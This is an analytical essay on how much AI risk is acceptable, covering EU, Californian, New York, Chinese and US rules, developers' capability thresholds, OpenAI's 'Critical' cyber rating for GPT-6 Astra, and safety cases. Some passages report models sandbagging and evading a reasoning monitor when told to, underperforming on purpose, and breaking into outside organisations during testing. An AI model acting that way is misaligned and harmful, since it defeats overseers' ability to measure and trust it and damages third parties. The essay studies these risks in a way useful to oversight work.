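The hospital case shows how much the choice of risk tolerance matters. The central estimate was 20 extra successful attacks a year, causing £100 million of harm. One decision-maker might tolerate £20 million of added harm a year, and another only £1 million.

A decision-maker who tolerates £20 million of added harm a year needs safeguards that stop 80% of it, which leaves about four extra attacks a year. One who tolerates £1 million needs safeguards that stop 99%, which leaves one extra attack every five years. If testing shows that the safeguards stop 90%, the residual risk (what remains after safeguards) is £10 million a year. The first decision-maker would release the model and the second would not, even though both accept the same test results and the same estimate of harm.

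The estimate was uncertain, however, and the choice of tolerance changes how much that matters:

| Estimated added harm a year | Share to stop if the tolerance is £20 million | Share to stop if the tolerance is £1 million |
|---|---|---|
| £6.25 million (bottom of the range) | None | 84% |
| £100 million (central estimate) | 80% | 99% |
| £1.6 billion (top of the range) | 98.75% | 99.94% |

The more lenient decision-maker may need no safeguards or nearly perfect ones, so a better estimate would be very valuable. The stricter one needs strong safeguards in every case and could start building them now.

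A stricter tolerance also requires more evidence. Suppose testers make independent attempts to get past the safeguards, the attempts resemble real attacks, and all of them fail. After 14 failed attempts, the testers could be 95% confident that the safeguards stop at least 80% of attempts. To be equally confident that the safeguards stop at least 99%, they would need about 300 failed attempts.

Neither figure is much use until someone specifies what it covers. If £20 million is the limit for a single model, five developers could each stay within it and together add £100 million of harm a year.

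## Who sets the limits in the absence of an agreed tolerance

No government has published a numerical limit on harm from general-purpose AI comparable to the £20 million limit. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists new legal requirements in the European Union, California and South Korea, along with voluntary guidance from China and others, and says it is too early to assess in detail how the new laws will affect risks. The European and Californian rules mostly govern how developers make decisions and what they disclose, so developers still choose how much risk to accept.

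### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which in EU law are severe risks specific to those models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Bengio was one of the chairs who drafted the Code's safety and security chapter. The drafters expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

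The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. If the developer in the hospital ransomware case signed the Code, it would have to do the following.

1. **Write the acceptance criteria.** The developer publishes nothing yet, but writes a framework that defines tiers for each systemic risk and justifies them. The tiers must describe what a model can do, they must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For cyberattacks, one tier might be "finds known faults in old software" and the next "takes an untrained person through a whole attack on a hospital". The developer also describes the safeguards each tier would require and forecasts when its models will reach a higher one.
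2. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer adds any others it finds and writes scenarios for each.
3. **Estimate them.** The developer tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros, or just a word such as "moderate".
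4. **Add a safety margin.** The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the test, for testers who failed to bring out its full abilities, and for users who get round the safeguards. If the higher tier starts when a model can complete nine of the ten stages of an attack, the developer might act at seven. The Code does not say how wide the margin should be.
5. **Decide.** The developer may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk from the model, acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards and restricting or withholding the model, then repeat the assessment.
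6. **Report.** The developer explains to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation stop being true. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The Office can allow 15 more business days if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and already has an interim report.

The Code never defines "acceptable". The two decision-makers in the hospital case, one who tolerates £20 million of added harm a year and one who tolerates £1 million, could both follow every step. Neither would have to state that figure, because the tiers must describe capabilities but need not include estimates of risk. A developer can therefore estimate the probability and severity of harm without comparing the result with a limit on either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis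 and Evaluation* (2025) summarises this part of the Code as a duty to set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", which is stronger than the final text.

The judgement of overall risk covers only one model, so the Code does not limit the total risk from several developers. Its rules on protecting models from theft also have a rising baseline. Developers do not have to follow them for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little, but each more capable open-weight release exempts more models.

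CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It considers the timing critical, because a developer that has fixed its criteria in advance cannot quietly relax them when a finished model exceeds them. The Code lets developers update their frameworks, but they must record how and why they changed them. They must also give the AI Office the full new version within five business days of confirming it, while the public gets at most a summary.

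### What the AI Office can do if it disagrees

An American power reactor cannot operate without a licence, but a developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model in Europe. An official who thinks a developer has accepted too much risk has to use the powers in the AI Act, which become more forceful in stages:

- Under *Article 91*, the Commission can request documents and information.
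- Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
- Under *Article 93*, the Commission can request safeguards if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers safeguards of its own, the Commission can make the offer binding.
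- Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules or ignores a request, whether intentionally or through negligence. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These are strong powers, but the Commission has no published figure to enforce. An aviation regulator can reject a design by showing that it exceeds the published limit for catastrophic failures. If the AI Office objected to a tolerance of £20 million, it would have to argue that the developer's criteria were not "appropriate" or that its justification was poor. The developer could answer that its criteria were as strict as anyone else's.

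#### Enforcement as of December 2026

The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

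The most prominent cases so far concern accidents during testing. In the summer, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a request, reported in November, for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from early December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

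It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, as Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models at the time. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Code supports that argument because its signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. Even if the Commission wins, the cases may establish only that the companies assessed their risks badly, not how much risk they are allowed to accept.

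### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does contain numbers. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

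- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

These figures determine which harms count as catastrophic, but not what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. A developer that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe each year accepts 10,000 times as much risk as one that accepts 1 in a million, yet both could comply with SB 53. The words "foreseeable and material" exclude far-fetched dangers but don't limit how probable the remaining ones can be. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, specified both an event, damage to the reactor core, and how rarely it should happen.

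A definition based on single incidents also leaves out harms that accumulate. In the hospital case, the model adds 20 successful attacks a year, each causing £5 million of harm, which comes to £1 billion over ten years. No single attack comes near the financial threshold, and few if any would kill or seriously injure more than 50 patients. SB 53's category for cyberattacks covers models that act without meaningful human oversight, but here the attacker is a person using the model, so the law treats none of this harm as catastrophic.

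The EU Code has reporting rules for smaller harms. Developers must report an incident within ten days of learning that their model's involvement led to a death, and within two days if it led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules do not set an acceptable number of such incidents.

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the framework. A developer can therefore be penalised for breaking its own limit but not for choosing a lax one. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template framework that combines material from the EU Code and SB 53, so companies can cover much of both in one document.

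### New York and China

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. That version defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from certain causes. It also prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This was a public standard for the risk itself, but it included no probability and would have left courts to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended to remove the prohibition and bring it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

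China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is non-binding guidance. It groups risks by whether they come from the technology, its use or its wider effects on society, and recommends countermeasures. It also proposes grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it is used. A system in a hospital could therefore receive a higher grade than the same system in a video game. The grades are useful for deciding where to be most careful, but they do not include a maximum acceptable probability of harm.

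| | Harms covered | Who judges how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Four compulsory risks, plus any other systemic risks the developer identifies | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Listed incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | The developer, which must publish its framework |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from certain causes | A court, by asking whether the risk was "unreasonable" |
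| China's Framework 2.0 | Risks from the technology, its use and its wider effects | No one in particular; the guidance is voluntary |

### Federal practice in the United States

The US government has intervened in model releases more directly than the EU and with less explanation. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

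A licensing system needs some standard for refusing a licence, but the government has not published one for the risk of AI models. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework. Officials may well have an unpublished standard, and it is reasonable to keep some details secret, such as how a model could help with a cyberattack. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's models returned because the risk had fallen, because officials had revised their estimate of it, or because officials had decided to accept more risk. Other developers cannot tell how to avoid the same treatment.

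### The United Nations

In November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a shared risk management framework for AI. Under such a framework, countries could agree on common terms, tests and reports without agreeing on a limit, much as companies do under the EU Code. This would make it easier to compare countries' decisions.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. The panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel also warns that by the time policymakers have clear evidence, it may be too late to act. This is a reason to set limits before the risk estimates are good, since waiting for agreement on the size of a risk means accepting that risk in the meantime.

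According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said at the launch that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Nuclear engineers cannot give such a guarantee for reactors either, so the lack of one does not determine how much risk from AI is acceptable. The panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027.

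### Developers' limits or public limits

The case for letting developers set the limits is that they know their models best and can revise their criteria as tests improve, while legislation takes years. Disclosure then holds them accountable. AI Frontiers expects the Code to make companies' practices safer, partly because companies commit to risk tiers in advance and publish summaries. Regulators can compare these commitments and press the companies with the weakest ones to improve.

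But disclosure helps only if someone can check the claims and act on them. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, with supporters including the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The organisations point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as test results. Even perfect verification would not give hospital patients, who never agreed to the risk, a say in setting the limit.

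Public limits would give that decision to officials who answer to the people at risk. They would also apply to every developer, so a cautious company would not lose business to a reckless one. A regulator could also limit the total harm from all models.

The strongest objection to such a limit is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well enough to enforce it. The estimates in the hospital case vary so widely that a developer could meet a legal limit of £50 million by choosing favourable assumptions, and a regulator would need considerable expertise to prove the developer wrong. When the Code's safety chairs finished their work in 2025, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

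This reply is a convincing argument against making a numerical limit a condition for release. It is a weaker argument against a public goal like the American nuclear safety goals, which guide the regulator's rules but are not a condition for licensing a plant. The Commission could publish a goal for deaths from AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and ask each developer to explain how its capability tiers would meet it.

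## Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Even with a public goal for limiting deaths from AI-assisted attacks, developers would have to decide when a particular model needs stronger protection. They decide this using thresholds, which are limits that trigger a stated action when a model reaches them. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply safeguards it named in advance if a model reaches a threshold.

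People who disagree about what AI will be able to do can still agree on a promise to add safeguards at a set threshold, because the promise requires little until a model gets close to that threshold. Someone who thinks no chatbot will ever help an amateur attack a hospital can accept it as easily as someone who expects this next year.

### The parts of a threshold

A complete threshold for the hospital ransomware case would have five parts. The developer measures how many of the ten stages of a simulated attack an untrained person completes with the model's help. It sets the limit at nine stages but acts at seven, which leaves a buffer of two. At seven, it must vet users and protect the model against theft before any release. Someone also has to confirm the result, ideally a tester who gains nothing from the release.

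Crossing a threshold changes nothing if the developer hasn't specified how it will respond. If it also hasn't specified how a crossing will be confirmed, the people who want to release the model decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company manages severe risks. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Outside testers may contribute evidence but do not make the decision.

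A buffer allows for ordinary errors in testing but gives less protection against sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that when it told the model to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it sandbags on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag.

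### Risk, capability and compute

Thresholds differ in what they limit, and the ones that developers can check earliest have the weakest connection to harm.

| | What it limits | When a developer can know the result | How well it tracks harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The estimated probability and severity of harm, such as £20 million of added harm a year | After testing the model and estimating how people will use it | Best, if the estimate is good |
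| Capability threshold | What a model can do, such as take an untrained person through an attack | Once there is a model to test, which can be partway through training | Partly, because harm also depends on users, safeguards and victims' defences |
| Compute threshold | The computing power used to train the model | Before training starts | Poorly |

Governments use compute thresholds mainly to decide which models their rules cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. A developer can work out the figure in advance from the number of chips and the length of the training run. Bengio acknowledged this in 2025 and added that computing power is relevant to many risks, but he called it an unreliable proxy. Two models trained with the same computing power can have very different abilities,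 for example if one learned mainly from chemistry papers and the other from film scripts.

By 2026, compute thresholds had another weakness. Developers can improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer on each task, and a threshold on training compute doesn't count this extra computing. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra worked for 29 hours, with up to 64 copies running as assistants, before it broke into a web browser. The same model would have shown much less of its ability in five minutes.

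Capability thresholds are closer to the harm, and developers rely on them most. In the interim edition, Bengio noted that developers can define these thresholds before a model has the capability, but left open whether anyone can do so accurately and whether keeping to them keeps risk acceptable. In the first full edition, he called capability only one of several possible indicators of risk and warned that testing capabilities is not a full risk assessment. He suggested that future thresholds might also account for the number of users. This would make sense in the hospital case, since a model with a hundred users will help with fewer attacks than the same model with a hundred million.

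In 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that companies' frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. The interim edition's question therefore remains unanswered, because unless a company states what level of risk is acceptable, nobody can check whether a capability threshold keeps risk at that level.

OpenAI's framework gives only the severity part of a risk threshold, defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The company promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but gives no probability. The hospital case would fall far outside this definition, since £100 million a year would take more than a thousand years to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI has other safeguards for smaller harms, but does not tie them to these thresholds.

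### From a risk tolerance to a limit on capability

In principle, a developer can calculate a capability threshold from a risk tolerance. Suppose the developer tolerates £20 million of added harm a year in the hospital case, and the model has no safeguards.

1. Each successful attack does £5 million of harm, so the tolerance allows four extra successes a year.
2. Untrained attackers make 2,000 attempts a year, and four is 0.2% of 2,000.
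3. Without the model, 1% of attempts succeed. The model may therefore raise the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, to 1.2%.

The central estimate was that the model raises the rate to 2%, which is five times the permitted increase. The limit also depends on the number of attempts, which is uncertain. The same tolerance would allow a rise of 0.8 percentage points with 500 attempts a year, but only 0.05 with 8,000.

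To find out whether a model stays within the limit, the developer could run an uplift study on a simulated hospital. The number of people needed in each group, with and without the model, is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model (0.01) and p₂ is the rate at the limit (0.012). The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so if the model made no difference, the study would wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the study would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The study would need about 43,000 people in each group.

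The study needs so many people because successes are rare. With 1,000 people in each group, the developer would expect 10 successes without the model and 12 with it, but chance alone often changes a count of 10 by three or more. If each of the 86,000 participants spent one day on the study, their time would add up to about 390 years of work. A developer that tolerated only £1 million of added harm would have to detect a rise in the success rate from 1% to 1.01%, which would require about 16 million people in each group.

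A smaller study can't show that a model is within the limit by finding no difference between the groups. If 50 people in each group attacked the hospital and nobody succeeded, that result would be about as likely with a model far over the limit as with a harmless one.

#### Why proxies are so much cheaper

Developers can shrink the study by testing only one stage of the attack. Suppose 40% of untrained people can get past the first stage without the model, and 2.5% of those go on to complete the attack, so 1% succeed overall. If the model raises the first-stage rate to 48% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises to 1.2%. Detecting a rise from 40% to 48% takes only about 600 people in each group.

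This saving depends on the assumption that the model changes nothing else. The study will underestimate the danger if the model also helps with later stages, and overestimate it if the extra people who pass the first stage are less skilled and fail later. Tests without human participants are even quicker, because a developer can run a model through thousands of tasks overnight, but they need a further assumption about how the model's score translates into what a person could do with it.

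### Thresholds in words

Developers describe most capability thresholds in words and use test scores as evidence that a model has crossed them. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with basic training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this assistance against a pre-AI baseline, the tools available in 2021, but does not quantify "meaningful".

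OpenAI makes the definition testable with "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may meet it. It based three of the four scores for High on the performance of experts at about the 80th percentile, and the other on the experts' most common answers. OpenAI also calculated a cautious score for Astra that counted refusals to answer as successes.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
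|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Obscure and hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36% | 48% | 63% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one only because of how OpenAI counted refusals. Two of the three tests it passed may also have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI still treated the model as having High capability, as a precaution. For its newer tests of Critical capability in biology, OpenAI acknowledged that choosing a threshold was difficult. It relied on internal discussions and, for three of the four tests, a survey of 14 outside experts.

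Expert scores are a sensible reference point, but no one knows how to convert them into a number of attacks. A threshold of 31% in virology could correspond to a negligible or an intolerable risk. The wording of thresholds also leaves much open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high. The High threshold refers to automation, but the commentary points out that an AI might greatly increase what human attackers can do before it automates their work. It also finds it very unclear how sure OpenAI would need to be that its safeguards against misuse work.

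### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. A model met the threshold for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's tests had clearly ruled out this ability in every earlier model. They could not do so for Opus 4, so Anthropic added the protections, although it had not established that the model met the threshold.

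Anthropic responded by making Opus 4 harder to steal and adding safeguards aimed narrowly at requests for help with such weapons. It called the decision precautionary and provisional, and said that the model did not need the next level of protection.

If a developer adds safeguards only after proving that a model is dangerous, a small or badly designed study makes release without them more likely. Under Anthropic's approach, which adds safeguards when danger cannot be ruled out, the same study leads to more protection. This is a reasonable way to deal with the sample-size problem, but it was easier because Anthropic could still release the model on schedule, and it would be much harder if the response were to stop development.

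### OpenAI's "Critical" rating in 2026

The highest level in OpenAI's April 2025 framework is Critical. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI said it would then "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which left much of the response to be defined later.

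#### The evidence for the rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, the company's first at this level.

The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's own experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer. The version it first attacked lacked some of the browser's usual protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Its perfect score on a public benchmark is weaker evidence, because its training data probably included some of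 the flaws.

Irregular, an outside security company, had less clear results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition requires success against "many" hardened systems or a new strategy against hardened targets, so Astra arguably did not meet it, but OpenAI took the more cautious view. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and that this supported the Critical rating for both. The models ran without safeguards, and nobody was actively defending the network.

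#### What OpenAI required and what it did

| Framework of April 2025 | Events of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add safeguards during development if a model is forecast to reach Critical | OpenAI announced tighter security and monitoring on 7 August, and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new controls |
| Halt further development until safeguards to a Critical standard have been specified | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but continued smaller-scale training |
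| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (which OpenAI said it expected to do) | OpenAI announced a revision on 18 August, then released Astra on 3 September under the existing definitions |
| Release a model only if safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient |

The threshold clearly had some effect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes great cost and delay, and says monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. But the threshold was not the only cause. OpenAI links the two-week pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved other models, so the company might have slowed down even without a Critical level.

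Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the promise took effect. The halt was meant to last only until OpenAI had specified the safeguards it considered necessary, and by the time it made its formal finding on 1 September, it had described them and put many in place. But OpenAI knew on 7 August that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. If it had treated that as a crossing, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, the framework would have required a halt, and a partial pause with smaller training runs is less than that. The wording also does not make clear whether "further development" means all work on the model or only work that makes it more capable.

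OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but it did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023, as models approached or reached the levels OpenAI had imagined. On 28 September, more than three weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described a framework for its new training practices as work in progress. The company therefore had to decide what a Critical model needed while it had one waiting for release, which an if-then commitment is supposed to prevent.

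The test for release was also loose. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider can't tell how good the safeguards had to be. On OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor. In the hospital case, safeguards about that effective would meet a tolerance of £20 million but not one of £1 million. The 91.5% figure is not an estimate of real misuse, because OpenAI has other protections and the attempts were deliberately difficult.

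OpenAI had also changed its release rules before this case arose. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the newer levels describe what a model can do without them, so a Critical model with good safeguards might have passed the old test. But the 2025 version removed the "medium" level, so outsiders lost a limit they could have compared with the company's later decisions.

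### Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures, whether or not other companies made the same promise. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause.

The company gave three main reasons. First, test results had become too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models had enough biological knowledge that quick tests could no longer show the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown it was high. Second, governments had been slower to regulate AI than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the policy. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the protections needed at higher levels, particularly against theft by the most capable states. Anthropic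 also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Besides the regular risk reports, it sets safety goals for the company and keeps a narrower commitment to delay development in some cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

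The argument about competitors, like the case for judging models by marginal risk, is somewhat persuasive for misuse but less so for accidents, because a company that stops training a dangerous model still prevents accidents with that model. Any competing company can also make this argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop. Anthropic knew about competition when it made its promise in 2023, and an unconditional promise to pause was valuable mainly because it would hold when pausing became expensive.

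In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers cited the February decision, and by 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. Anthropic's defenders can reply that it changed the policy openly, before it had to break it. They can add that a company could have avoided the embarrassment by quietly interpreting its thresholds so that no model ever crossed them. Openness is a real advantage, but it does not replace the protection that Anthropic had promised people outside the company.

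The companies followed through most fully on responses that still allowed them to release the model, though these cases involve only two companies. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections on weak evidence, and OpenAI paid for extensive monitoring. But OpenAI carried out its promised halt only in part, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before that promise was tested. Existing law does little to change this, because a developer does not violate its framework if it rewrites the framework first.

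## Safety cases

A threshold can trigger safeguards, but someone still has to show that the model is safe enough to release with those safeguards. In several older industries, the operator is responsible for showing this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The practice has since spread to fields such as car making, health care and high-rise buildings.

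A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an inconclusive study leads to more caution, as with Anthropic's precaution for Claude Opus 4. This gives the developer a reason to fund a better study.

### From the top claim to the evidence

The top-level claim in a safety case is about the whole system, for example that a plant's risk of releasing radiation is below the regulator's limit. Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so the operator divides it into sub-claims that would together make it true, and divides those again until each one is narrow enough to support with evidence such as test results or inspection records.

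The operator also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a safety valve opened in all of 1,000 tests. Unless the tests reproduced the heat and pressure of an emergency, the results don't support the claim that the valve will open in one. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt any step in this argument a "defeater". The operator must answer each defeater or record it as a remaining risk that somebody has agreed to accept.

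Two notations for safety cases are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses a diagram in which goals branch into smaller goals until each branch ends in a reference to data or results. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses separate boxes for claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. Feakins and colleagues cite a figure that about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN by 2014.

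### A safety case for the hospital example

*Safety Cases* (2024), an influential early paper on safety cases for advanced AI, describes an "inability argument", a developer's argument that a system could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. A red team works out how someone could use the system to do harm, then designs proxy tasks so that a system that fails them could not do the harm either. The developer gives the model extra training to bring out its full ability, then tests it on the tasks.

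For the hospital, the top claim could be that the model cannot give an untrained person meaningful help with a ransomware attack. The developer would need all four of these sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence should support it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team found every important way the model could help | A list of the stages of an attack, written with hospital security staff and ransomware investigators | These people know where attackers get stuck | The list covers the break-in, but the model helps most by negotiating the ransom |
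| A model that could help would pass the proxy tasks | Experts' judgement that each task is easier than the real stage | A model that fails the easy version should fail the hard one | The tasks test the model alone, but a person and a model together may manage what neither could do separately |
| The model cannot do the tasks | No successes in 50 attempts | A capable model would probably have succeeded at least once | At 95% confidence, 50 failures still allow a true success rate of almost 6% |
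| The tests brought out the model's full ability | Scores after extra training, with good tools and plenty of computing time | Attackers are unlikely to get more out of the model than its developer can | The model underperforms on purpose, or someone builds better tools after the release |

Doubts about the sub-claims add up. If the developer is 90% sure of each one and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66% (0.9⁴). If the doubts are related, that chance could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The top claim might be true even if a sub-claim is false, but the safety case would no longer show that it is.

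Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. By late 2026 a developer could not honestly make this one for a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had taken over a well-protected simulated network without human help. The developer would have to argue instead that its safeguards work, which is harder because attackers keep looking for ways around them.

### What "acceptably safe" means without a limit

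The hospital safety case does not define "meaningful" help, and more testing would not fix that. If a regulator had capped the model's added harm at £20 million a year, meaningful help would be anything that raised attackers' success rate by more than 0.2 percentage points. Without a cap, the developer could define it as doubling the success rate. A model that raised the rate from 1% to 1.9% would then pass, although it would add 18 successful attacks and £90 million of harm a year.

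Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers wrongly use safety cases to set limits. A safety case can show that a system meets a limit, but the limit has to be set first. They criticise Google DeepMind's safety framework for using a safety case to set the target for how robust a model's safeguards should be.

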